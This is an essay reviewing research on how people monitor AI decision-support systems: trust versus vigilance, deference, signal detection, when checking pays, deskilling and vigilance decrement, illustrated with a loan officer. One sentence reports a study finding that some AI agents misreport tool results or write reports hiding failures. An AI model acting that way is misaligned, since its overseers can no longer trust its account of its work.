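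The more authority a decision-support system has in its user's eyes, the more likely she is to resolve a conflict between its output and her own judgment by changing her mind. A loan officer who sees a low score and a letter about parental leave may notice the conflict but wrongly conclude that parental leave matters more to repayment than she had thought.

Some psychologists think that people accept what they hear by default and evaluate it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up definitions such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. If something distracted participants during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. But participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick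 is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Sperber and colleagues also raise a more general problem for default trust. People who become critical only when circumstances call for it must be able to recognize those circumstances, which already requires vigilance. They suggest that trust and vigilance operate side by side, as they do on a crowded street. Pedestrians walk among strangers without worrying, yet they keep track of where others are heading and become more careful when someone behaves oddly. Most of this is unconscious and doesn't make the walk less pleasant.

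### What remains when the source is a chatbot

Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, note that someone searching the web cannot see the author's face or hear a tone of voice, often doesn't know who the author is, and may be taken in by a well-designed page. But she still has to choose among several sources and put an answer together herself. A chatbot usually gives her one complete and coherent answer, without the debates, methods and assumptions behind it. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik cite behavioural research in which people spent less time comparing sources when they used conversational AI than when they used a search engine. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new difficulty.

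This is difficult partly because good writing has become weaker evidence of competence. A person's clear, detailed explanation of a point of tax law is some evidence that they know the subject, because it is hard to write one otherwise. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. A patient, helpful tone is weak evidence too, because a chatbot can produce it with almost none of the time and goodwill a person would need. A user who wants to ask about interests, as one would with Joan and her prints, has to consider the company that built the system and what it gains from its use.

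A chatbot's past accuracy still helps people judge whether to trust it, although it may be good at one task and poor at a similar one, and an update can change its performance on both. People who open links to sources can recover some of the missing cues about reliability.

Of the cues people use to decide whether to trust a source, the coherence of its content is least weakened when the source is an automated system, because checking it depends on what the reader knows, not on the source's manner. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, imagine a woman called Faiza who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She is not an expert, but she knows the deep sea is dark, so she would reject an answer that said they get it directly from sunlight. If the chatbot said they eat certain rocks, she would probably believe it. Checking for coherence therefore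 helps people least with the subjects they know least about, which are often the ones they ask about.

### Vigilance without searching

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a two-page abstract, offers a way to combine trust and vigilance. It accepts Nguyen's view that people can trust a thing by not questioning it, but argues that they should never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is. It describes epistemic vigilance as a disposition to suspend unquestioning trust, perhaps only temporarily, when certain signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. A vigilant user does not actively search for these signs, because doing so would be incompatible with trust.

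On this view, the officer can accept sound recommendations without wondering about any of them, as long as she would stop if a letter contradicted the score. Like Frankfurt's coasting driver, she is ready to intervene if necessary.

The proposal is incomplete, because a disposition to respond to signs is useless unless something detects them. The active search it rules out can therefore only be a deliberate one. The unconscious monitoring that Levy and Sperber and colleagues describe could detect the signs, but only if the officer reads enough of each file. If she looks only at the score, she will never see the letter, however disposed she is to respond to it.

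This disposition is also in tension with Nguyen's trust, which includes a tendency to deflect questions. The two are easily compatible when a sign of error is strong. But when a score is only slightly lower than the officer would have expected, she will tend to let it pass because she trusts the system, while a less trusting colleague might look into it and find an error. Someone who trusts a system in this way has to accept missing some faint signs, which seems reasonable for a shopping list but less so for a cancer diagnosis.

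A person can trust a system's individual outputs while doubting the system in general. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails but still acts on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Likewise, the officer could continue to accept today's scores while asking the bank to test how the system treats career breaks.

Naeem and Hauser explain how someone might acquire the right disposition. They are responding to Michael Wheeler, who worries that once people stop noticing a tool, as a skilled carpenter stops noticing a hammer, they may accept its errors without realizing it. Wheeler therefore proposed designing some AI systems so that users remain aware of them. Naeem and Hauser think this is often unnecessary. In their main example, a blind woman called Saira wears EarSpeak, an imaginary earpiece that names the objects in front of her. After a year she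 no longer notices the voice and is just aware that there is a door ahead. But if EarSpeak is silent when she knows she is facing her kitchen table, the mismatch draws her attention back to the device.

They say that a person has "epistemically integrated" a way of forming beliefs when it is reliable and she is in a position to notice if it stops being so. She can get there by learning how the tool works and when it fails, or, usually more slowly, by using it until its outputs are so connected with her other beliefs that errors clash with them. Sometimes she can learn to use only the reliable part of a tool. Another user, Amna, has an early version of EarSpeak that fails to report doors. She learns to believe it when it names an object and to conclude nothing when it doesn't.

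These cases show that a person can stay responsive to a tool she has stopped noticing, but because they are invented, they cannot show how often people do. Saira also depends heavily on what she already knows. In a stranger's kitchen, she would not find EarSpeak's silence odd and might walk into the table. Naeem and Hauser recognize this limit and recommend that expert systems be used by experts, who know more and so have more chances to notice an error. A cardiologist would balk if a surgical system suggested cutting a vein she had learned to treat with great care. Naeem and Hauser accept that systems prone to many subtle errors should be designed to keep users aware of the tool, which is close to what Wheeler wanted.

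### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

If the officer notices a conflict between the system's recommendation and her own view, she still has to decide how much her view should count. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. According to preemption, if a system is a recognised authority on a question, its output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a belief. According to the total-evidence view, the output is one more reason, perhaps a very weighty one, to weigh with the others.

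The case for preemption rests on track records. If a source is more reliable than she is, mixing in her own judgement will tend to make her less accurate. Suppose that the officer would be right in 85% of cases on her own and that her errors are independent of the system's. Since each decision is to approve or refuse, one of them must be right whenever they disagree:

- The system is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of files.
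- She is right and the system is wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of files.

She and the system would disagree on about seven of the 40 files, and the system would be right in 77% of those disagreements. If she followed her own view in half of them, chosen at random, her overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

But she does not have to choose at random. If she has read the letter and knows that the system uses only last year's income, her chance of being right about that applicant is probably much better than 23%. She should override the system when she can tell that she is more likely to be right, and preemption does not allow this. Its defenders could reply that people overestimate how well they can pick out such cases and would do better with a strict rule. That may be true of some people and tasks, but defenders would have to show it for each.

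Lange raises several further objections to preemption. An authority may overlook something a layperson knows, and people used to deferring may struggle to recognize that they are deferring to the wrong authority. Someone who replaces her own reasons with an opaque system's output gets no new reasons, so she ends up with a conclusion she does not understand. Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI because it lacks the signs of failure that human experts show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This claim is too broad for current chatbots, which often express uncertainty and set out some reasoning. But these features help users only if they correlate with how likely the answer is to be wrong.

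On Lange's own account, a user should withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the area in which the system has been validated, when evidence shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not account for. Otherwise she should defer. The officer's letter is a clear example of the last condition.

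Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but it is closer to preemption than the name suggests, because a user who finds none of these problems simply defers. A supporter of preemption could accept most of the list, since a system that is biased or working outside its area may not be an authority on the question. The two views disagree mainly about whether independent evidence entitles a user to depart from a system that she still regards as an authority.

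In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) criticise the approach of Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* and argue that uncritical deference to authority is irrational. Preemption need not be uncritical, however, because an officer who uses a system still has to judge whether it deserves its authority. She is then vigilant about the system rather than the individual applicant. But if she always defers, she discovers few of the system's errors and so has little evidence for that judgement.

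The total-evidence view requires more vigilance, because the officer also has to notice when she has information that the system lacks. This protects applicants better, but she has to keep thinking about each file, so she loses some of the freedom from questioning that, in Nguyen's view, makes trust valuable. Lange admits that the view is demanding in practice.

### When nothing looks wrong

Suppose a credit agency has mixed up two people with the same name and put one man's missed payments on the other man's record, so the scoring system gives the other man a low score. The agency's report is in his file and agrees with the score, and the officer has no reason to doubt either. She has the disposition that *Caveat Usor* recommends, but she still refuses him, as a colleague without it would. Lange's conditions do not help either, since the officer has no evidence of bias, no conflicting authority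 and no independent information.

Errors of omission can be just as hard to notice. If an appointment fails to appear in Nguyen's calendar, he sees what looks like a free afternoon. If hospital software fails to warn of sepsis, the clinician sees the same screen she would see for a patient not at risk. Amna could learn to ignore EarSpeak's silence only because she kept bumping into doors.

The officer who refuses the wrong man may still be governing her own decision, in the sense that she would have responded to a sign of the error if there had been one, but this does not help the applicant. To catch such an error, someone would have to check without waiting for a sign, for example by confirming the identity behind a random sample of credit reports. According to *Caveat Usor*, searching for errors in this way is incompatible with trust, so the officer could not do it herself and still trust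 the system, though a colleague could do it while she trusted the system. Whether she can both trust the system and protect applicants through her own vigilance therefore depends on how many of its errors produce signs she would recognize.

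## What it takes to catch a wrong suggestion, and when checking pays

A loan officer who is ready to doubt a score still needs information to judge it by. She might have a failure signal, a perceptible sign that the system may be wrong in this case, such as a message that few past applicants had incomes as irregular as this applicant's. Or she might have independent evidence, information about the case that the system did not use. The letter about parental leave is independent evidence, but the credit report that mixed up two men with the same name is not, because the system used it to calculate the score.

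She also needs the skill to see what the letter implies about last year's income, and the time to open it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly write that whether people overseeing AI systems catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well the available interventions work. None of these makes up for the lack of another. An expert will miss the letter if she has only thirty seconds per file, and a novice may read it without seeing that it matters, even with an hour to spend.

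### Why AI systems rarely look broken

Most tools give their users some warning of failure. Buijsman and colleagues start with a shovel, whose owner can see damage before she digs and feel it when she picks the shovel up. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how it tends to fail. If a patient stops holding their breath during a scan, the radiologist notices and pauses it because the image would be inaccurate. Pilots memorize what to do when particular cockpit indicators light up. But Boeing 737 Max aircraft failed in a way pilots had not learned to recognize, so the pilots did not know what was wrong or how to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues note that this counts as a serious design error.

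AI systems usually come without such warnings, though their failures follow patterns. They are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they pick up correlations that don't hold elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that relies too heavily on colour may mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. But knowing about these patterns doesn't help a user much if she can't tell which inputs are unusual or which correlations the system relies on. She then has only an overall accuracy figure, which is the same for every file.

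A confidence score beside each output would help if it fell whenever the output was likely to be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues doubt that current scores are good enough, because researchers can make tiny changes to an input that make a system give a very wrong answer with high confidence. These cases show that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but not that scores are useless on ordinary inputs, where even a rough score might help the officer decide which files to open first.

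The contrast with older tools also comes partly from experience. Radiologists know the weaknesses of MRI scanners because people have studied and taught those weaknesses. A bank could similarly record where its scoring system goes wrong and add a warning to files of that kind, such as those that mention a career break.

Wrong suggestions are harder to catch when they come from AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a user can review them. Some agents also misreport what a tool returned or write reports that conceal a failure, so a user who looks for signs of trouble in the agent's own account may find none. Mitchell and colleagues add that users often treat fluent prose or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, though neither is reliable.

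### Do people lose the skill?

A failure signal is useful only to someone who can interpret it, and people may lose that ability when a system does the work for them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them degrades the abilities that oversight requires, but the evidence for this is mixed.

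The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

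It is uncertain whether the software caused this. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published criticisms, describes these last two results as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

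Another reason for caution is that in the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they did use the software, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. The difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

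| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **7 inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the Polish result is real, the loss may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, since the software made no measurable difference to their results while they had it.

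Randomized experiments show a clearer effect, though over minutes rather than months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 participants after exclusions, those who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved only 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not establish that asking for answers caused the difference. Participants also earned the same whether or not their answers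 were right, so some of the effect may reflect less willingness to try.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

An officer who joins the bank after it has installed the scoring system has no earlier skill to lose, but may never acquire it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the experiments on learning with AI. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, access to GPT-4 improved results on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more and caused no detectable harm in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used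 an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. Fan concludes that the results seem to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but notes that no experiment has randomized this directly. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise argues that how people use AI matters, not whether they have it.

Little of this research measures the ability to judge somebody else's answer, which the loan officer needs. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one study that comes closer. AI help immediately improved people's accuracy in verifying claims, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session. Over several weeks, they also became less accurate on new items that they judged right after using the AI. For finance, Buijsman and colleagues cite an investigation by Wessel in which professionals reported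 knowing less about customer and financial data, and about how to do tasks without AI, as they relied on it more. This evidence is weaker because self-reports can't show how many errors these professionals would miss.

### Unable to tell, or reluctant to object?

Suppose the officer catches fewer wrong recommendations this year than last. She may have become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, or she may now need stronger grounds before she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations.

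It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. In the simplest version of the theory, each file gives her some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. Her sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

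d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Her criterion is the amount of suspicion at which she rejects a recommendation, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A criterion of zero means that she leans neither way, and a positive one means that she is reluctant to reject.

If she rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) about −1.64, so her sensitivity is about 1.90 and her criterion about 0.70. Suppose her manager then requires a written justification for every rejection, and her criterion rises to 1.1. Her hit rate falls to about 44% and her false-alarm rate to about 2%, although she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones as well as before.

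To tell why her hit rate dropped, the bank has to count her false alarms as well as the errors she misses. If her hit rate had dropped to 44% while she still rejected 5% of correct recommendations, her sensitivity would have fallen to about 1.49. Training might help then, but it would do little for an officer who sees the errors and doesn't think it worth the trouble to object. Researchers who study the vigilance decrement also have to work out whether people who have been monitoring for a long time have become less able to detect signals or less willing to report them.

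The distinction also matters for the colonoscopy evidence. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, so the detection rate is not quite a hit rate, and the Polish study has no false-alarm rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor could search less carefully for these reasons without having lost any skill.

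### When a check is worth its cost

Even a skilled officer shouldn't check everything, because checks take time and sometimes lead her to reject a correct recommendation. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss she avoids by catching an error, M the loss from rejecting a correct recommendation, and c the cost of a check. On average, a check pays if

p·H·L > c + (1 − p)·F·M

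The left side is what she can expect to save by catching an error. The right side is the cost of the check plus the expected damage from false alarms.

Suppose that L and M are both 1,000 euros and that a check takes half an hour with the applicant's documents, which costs 20 euros in working time. H is 0.60 and F is 0.05, as before. Since 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong (p = 0.05), checking a file at random gains an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 30 euros. It costs an average of 20 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 67.50 euros, so she loses 37.50 euros per check. Checking pays only when p exceeds about 10.8%.

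Checking would still lose money if she rejected a recommendation only when she was very suspicious. The criterion that gives the best average result is ln[(1 − p)M / (pL)] / d', which here is about 1.55. With that criterion, a check would gain about 8 euros but cost 20.

A failure signal makes a large difference. Suppose that a warning flags four of the day's 40 files and that 40% of the recommendations in those four are wrong. Checking a flagged file gains 240 euros and costs 50. The daily averages are as follows:

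| | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Correct decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept all 40** | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| **Check all 40** | 1.2 | 1.9 | 93% | −1,500 euros |
| **Check the 4 flagged** | 0.96 | 0.12 | 97% | +760 euros |

Checking all 40 files would also take 20 hours. Checking the four flagged files takes two hours, which leaves ten minutes for each of the others.

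The officer might also spot the same four files herself, without a warning from the software. If she can do this by glancing through all 40, the glances are worthwhile as long as they cost less than 19 euros per file (760 / 40). One way to understand the practical value of vigilance is that it lets her notice which files have a much higher p than the rest, though she still has to check them.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. If the officer follows a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, the applicant may lose a home or a business, while the bank loses only the interest. Most of the loss falls on the bank if she overrides a correct one. If she counts the harm to the applicant, she might set L at 3,000 euros for recommended refusals and leave M at 1,000. Checking such a file then gains 90 euros and still costs 67.50, so she should check every recommended refusal, even without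 a warning, if she has the time. Choosing L and M is therefore partly a moral decision, and if the bank chooses them, she applies the bank's values when she follows the rule.

People may also weigh the effort of checking differently from the rule, since they make the effort and the loss often falls on someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Someone who behaves this way may be responding sensibly to the effort required of her while checking less than the applicants would want.

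### How much checking is enough?

The rule helps clarify what it means to accuse someone of complacency, or monitoring an automated system less well than the situation requires. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can fairly be called complacent without a standard for how often they should have looked. Missing an error doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, quotes their warning that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals.

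By the standard in the loan example, an officer who checks only flagged files isn't complacent, even though she misses about one error a day. An officer who checks nothing isn't complacent either if there are no warnings and every file has the same 5% chance of error. An officer who ignores the four flagged files is complacent, even on a day when all four recommendations happen to be correct.

The right standard is not obvious, however. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best pattern of looking does not depend on how reliable the automation is. The checking rule, by contrast, calls for fewer checks of a more reliable system because p is lower. Someone who looks less often at a system that has proved reliable could therefore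 be complacent by one standard and sensible by the other, and an investigator would have to defend the choice of standard.

The checking rule also depends on the officer knowing p. If the system got worse and 15% of its recommendations were wrong, checking every file would pay, with a gain of 90 euros per file against a cost of 62.50. But an officer who had stopped checking unflagged files might never find out. Checking a small random sample of them would be enough to reveal whether p has changed, which makes these checks worthwhile even if they lose money on average.

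Practice is another reason to check more than the rule recommends. If disuse lowered her hit rate from 60% to 40% and her false-alarm rate stayed the same, the break-even p would rise from 10.8% to about 15.6%. She would then have reason to check fewer files, which would give her even less practice. The evidence on skill loss leaves it unclear how quickly this would happen, if at all.

### Do people and AI do better together?

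Checking all 40 files lowered accuracy from 95% for the system alone to 93% for the officer and the system together. Something similar seems to happen in many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

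The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 results, mostly about older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The 2024 and 2026 collections hardly overlap, which makes the pattern more convincing. But the pattern is an average over very different tasks, and few of the newer experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

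How well people and AI do together depends heavily on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. Both findings can hold if people follow a strong system often enough to improve on their own results but, like the loan officer who checks everything, override it too often, or in the wrong cases, to match it.

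When she checks only the flagged files, 97% of the decisions are correct, more than the system gets right alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to do better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. They caution that this comparison is exploratory, since studies with a division of labour may differ in other ways too. Still, the finding fits the idea that the benefit of human judgement depends on where it is used.

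People can learn where those places are only if they find out how their decisions turned out, and the loan officer gets little of that feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the poor results in the 2024 analysis partly reflect how researchers study collaboration, and proposes paying more attention to feedback on outcomes.

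The article also notes that human and AI judgements reliably do better together when each is made independently and a statistical formula combines them. A bank could do this by asking the officer for her estimate before showing her the score. Applicants might well benefit, but the formula would determine the result, with the officer's estimate as only one input.

### What the rule leaves out

The officer might mind this even if the formula made fewer mistakes than she does. The checking rule leaves out this concern because it counts only the outcomes of decisions and the effort of checking them. If two ways of working led to the same outcomes with the same effort, the rule would give no reason to prefer the one in which she made up her own mind. There could be such a reason if vigilance is part of self-governance.

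One could add a term, v, to the left side of the rule for the value of deciding for oneself. In the original example, v would have to be more than 37.50 euros per file to justify checking all 40. Expressing this value in euros may be artificial, but it makes clear that deciding for oneself can cause losses and raises the question of who bears them. If the officer checks everything, she corrects 1.2 errors a day and introduces 1.9 new ones, and the bank and its applicants bear the losses. A patient choosing between two treatments for herself bears most of the consequences, so she can reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of a worse result in order to make the choice.

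## How attention fades while a person monitors a system

The checking rule uses a fixed hit rate for the loan officer, but her hit rate may drop within a single shift, as psychologists have known since the 1940s. It may also drop over weeks or months as she gets used to a system that seldom fails.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, they were well trained and obviously motivated, yet missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

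Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. A two-hour watch had about 7,200 movements, of which 72, or about 1%, were double jumps.

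Participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Later researchers found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. These are averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that individual results rarely follow such a smooth curve.

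Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. Others had to listen for a telephone message during the watch. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Either the encouragement or the interruption may have helped. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, credits the interruption and adds that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth found further support for this reading when he told some participants to be on high alert while a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, and they did no better than the rest. If the same holds for office work, a manager who emails the loan officer a reminder to be careful will achieve little.

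### Why people miss more as time passes

One family of theories holds that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. This fits the finding that performance falls more steeply in demanding tasks and in people who have slept too little. But these theories are often vague about what the resources are, and they do not easily account for how quickly people recover. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, although half a minute seems too short to restore resources that are supposed to recover slowly.

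Other psychologists blame boredom. They argue that a monotonous task gives people too little to do, so they begin to do it mindlessly or think about something else. Participants do report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and they sometimes perform better when experimenters make the task more varied or add a second one. But boredom doesn't easily explain why performance can also decline more steeply on harder tasks. Both explanations could be right if people do best at a moderate level of demand. One experiment found that performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though researchers have not always replicated this.

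More recent theories do not assume that anything runs out. According to the opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing with a task against whatever else they could be doing. The model implies that even someone who is not tired may start to look less closely, and it is close to the one Murray uses to explain lapses into routine. According to a related theory, people's minds wander by default, and people gradually exert less control to prevent it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the support for this second theory as initial and not yet extensive.

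People may also become less willing to report what they see. Participants in these experiments usually start by expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare the signals are, they demand stronger evidence before responding, so they catch fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. If he is right, part of the decrement is a sensible adjustment to the true signal rate.

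Researchers have argued for sixty years about how much of the decline comes from this shift of criterion and how much from a real loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity fell in most of them. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues objected that people in modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. When these people become more cautious, their hits can fall but their false alarms barely can, and the standard formulas count this as lost sensitivity. To test this, they had participants watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in other animals as lures. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers counted only responses to targets and lures, they found that participants became more cautious during the task but no less sensitive.

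McCarley and Yamani then varied the strength of the signals, which let them separate out a third component, lapses, in which a person fails to respond however clear the signal is. Their 2021 study found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Later studies with the same method found the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. The current evidence therefore favours a combination of growing caution and moments of inattention. Sensitivity probably does decline in some very demanding tasks, such as when faint signals arrive in a rapid stream and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. *The vigilance decrement* argues that a loss of sensitivity should not be ruled out altogether, and that no single theory is likely to explain everything. The cause of the lapses is still unsettled. Boredom and opportunity cost both explain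 them reasonably well, and both could be involved.

The clock's pointer moved 3,600 times an hour, whereas the loan officer sees five files. By mid-afternoon, she is unlikely to have lost the ability to understand a letter about parental leave. She is more likely to leave some letters unread, or to read them and need more convincing before she objects.

It is debatable how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create the decrement by making people keep watch for no real purpose. In one study of mammogram reading, where a miss could mean an undetected cancer, sensitivity did not fall over time. High stakes can't fully explain this, because the wartime radar operators' performance declined despite them, and drivers of partly automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events. Mammograms may hold people's attention because each one requires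 active examination. If so, the officer may also stay attentive as long as she is still examining her files.

### Getting used to a system that works

Unlike Mackworth's participants, who watched the pointer themselves, people who work with decision support monitor a system that is already monitoring for them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how this affects their monitoring. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, keeping a target centred and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions.

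*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 people in more detail. The display had four meters for temperature and pressure, and a pointer drifted from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the routine detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. For half the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the others. For the other half of the participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels.

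All the participants knew that the routine would miss some malfunctions, but after about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. In the experiment with 24 people, the varying group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The experimenters then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did worse than the varying group.

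Within the constant group, whether the routine caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference to how well participants caught the ones it missed. But the two subgroups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. At the lower level participants had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, so the rarity of failures can't fully explain why they missed them. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this effect of constancy from the idea that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

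Participants' other tasks also affected how well they monitored. When they only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. In the 24-person experiment, the instructions also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, so they may have divided their attention quite reasonably. Without a standard for how often they should have looked at the meters, it isn't clear that "complacency" is the right word. At the bank, an officer who also answers the telephone will probably miss more than one who only reads files, but relieving her of the telephone means paying someone else to answer it.

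### Bainbridge's irony

Making the system more reliable to compensate for fading attention can leave the operator less prepared when it fails, an irony Bainbridge described in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize her argument, the operator loses both skill and awareness of the system's circumstances. An operator who runs a process by hand knows what has just happened and what is likely to happen next, but one who only receives information about it has to work this out when the system fails. The failures she has to handle also tend to be rare and difficult.

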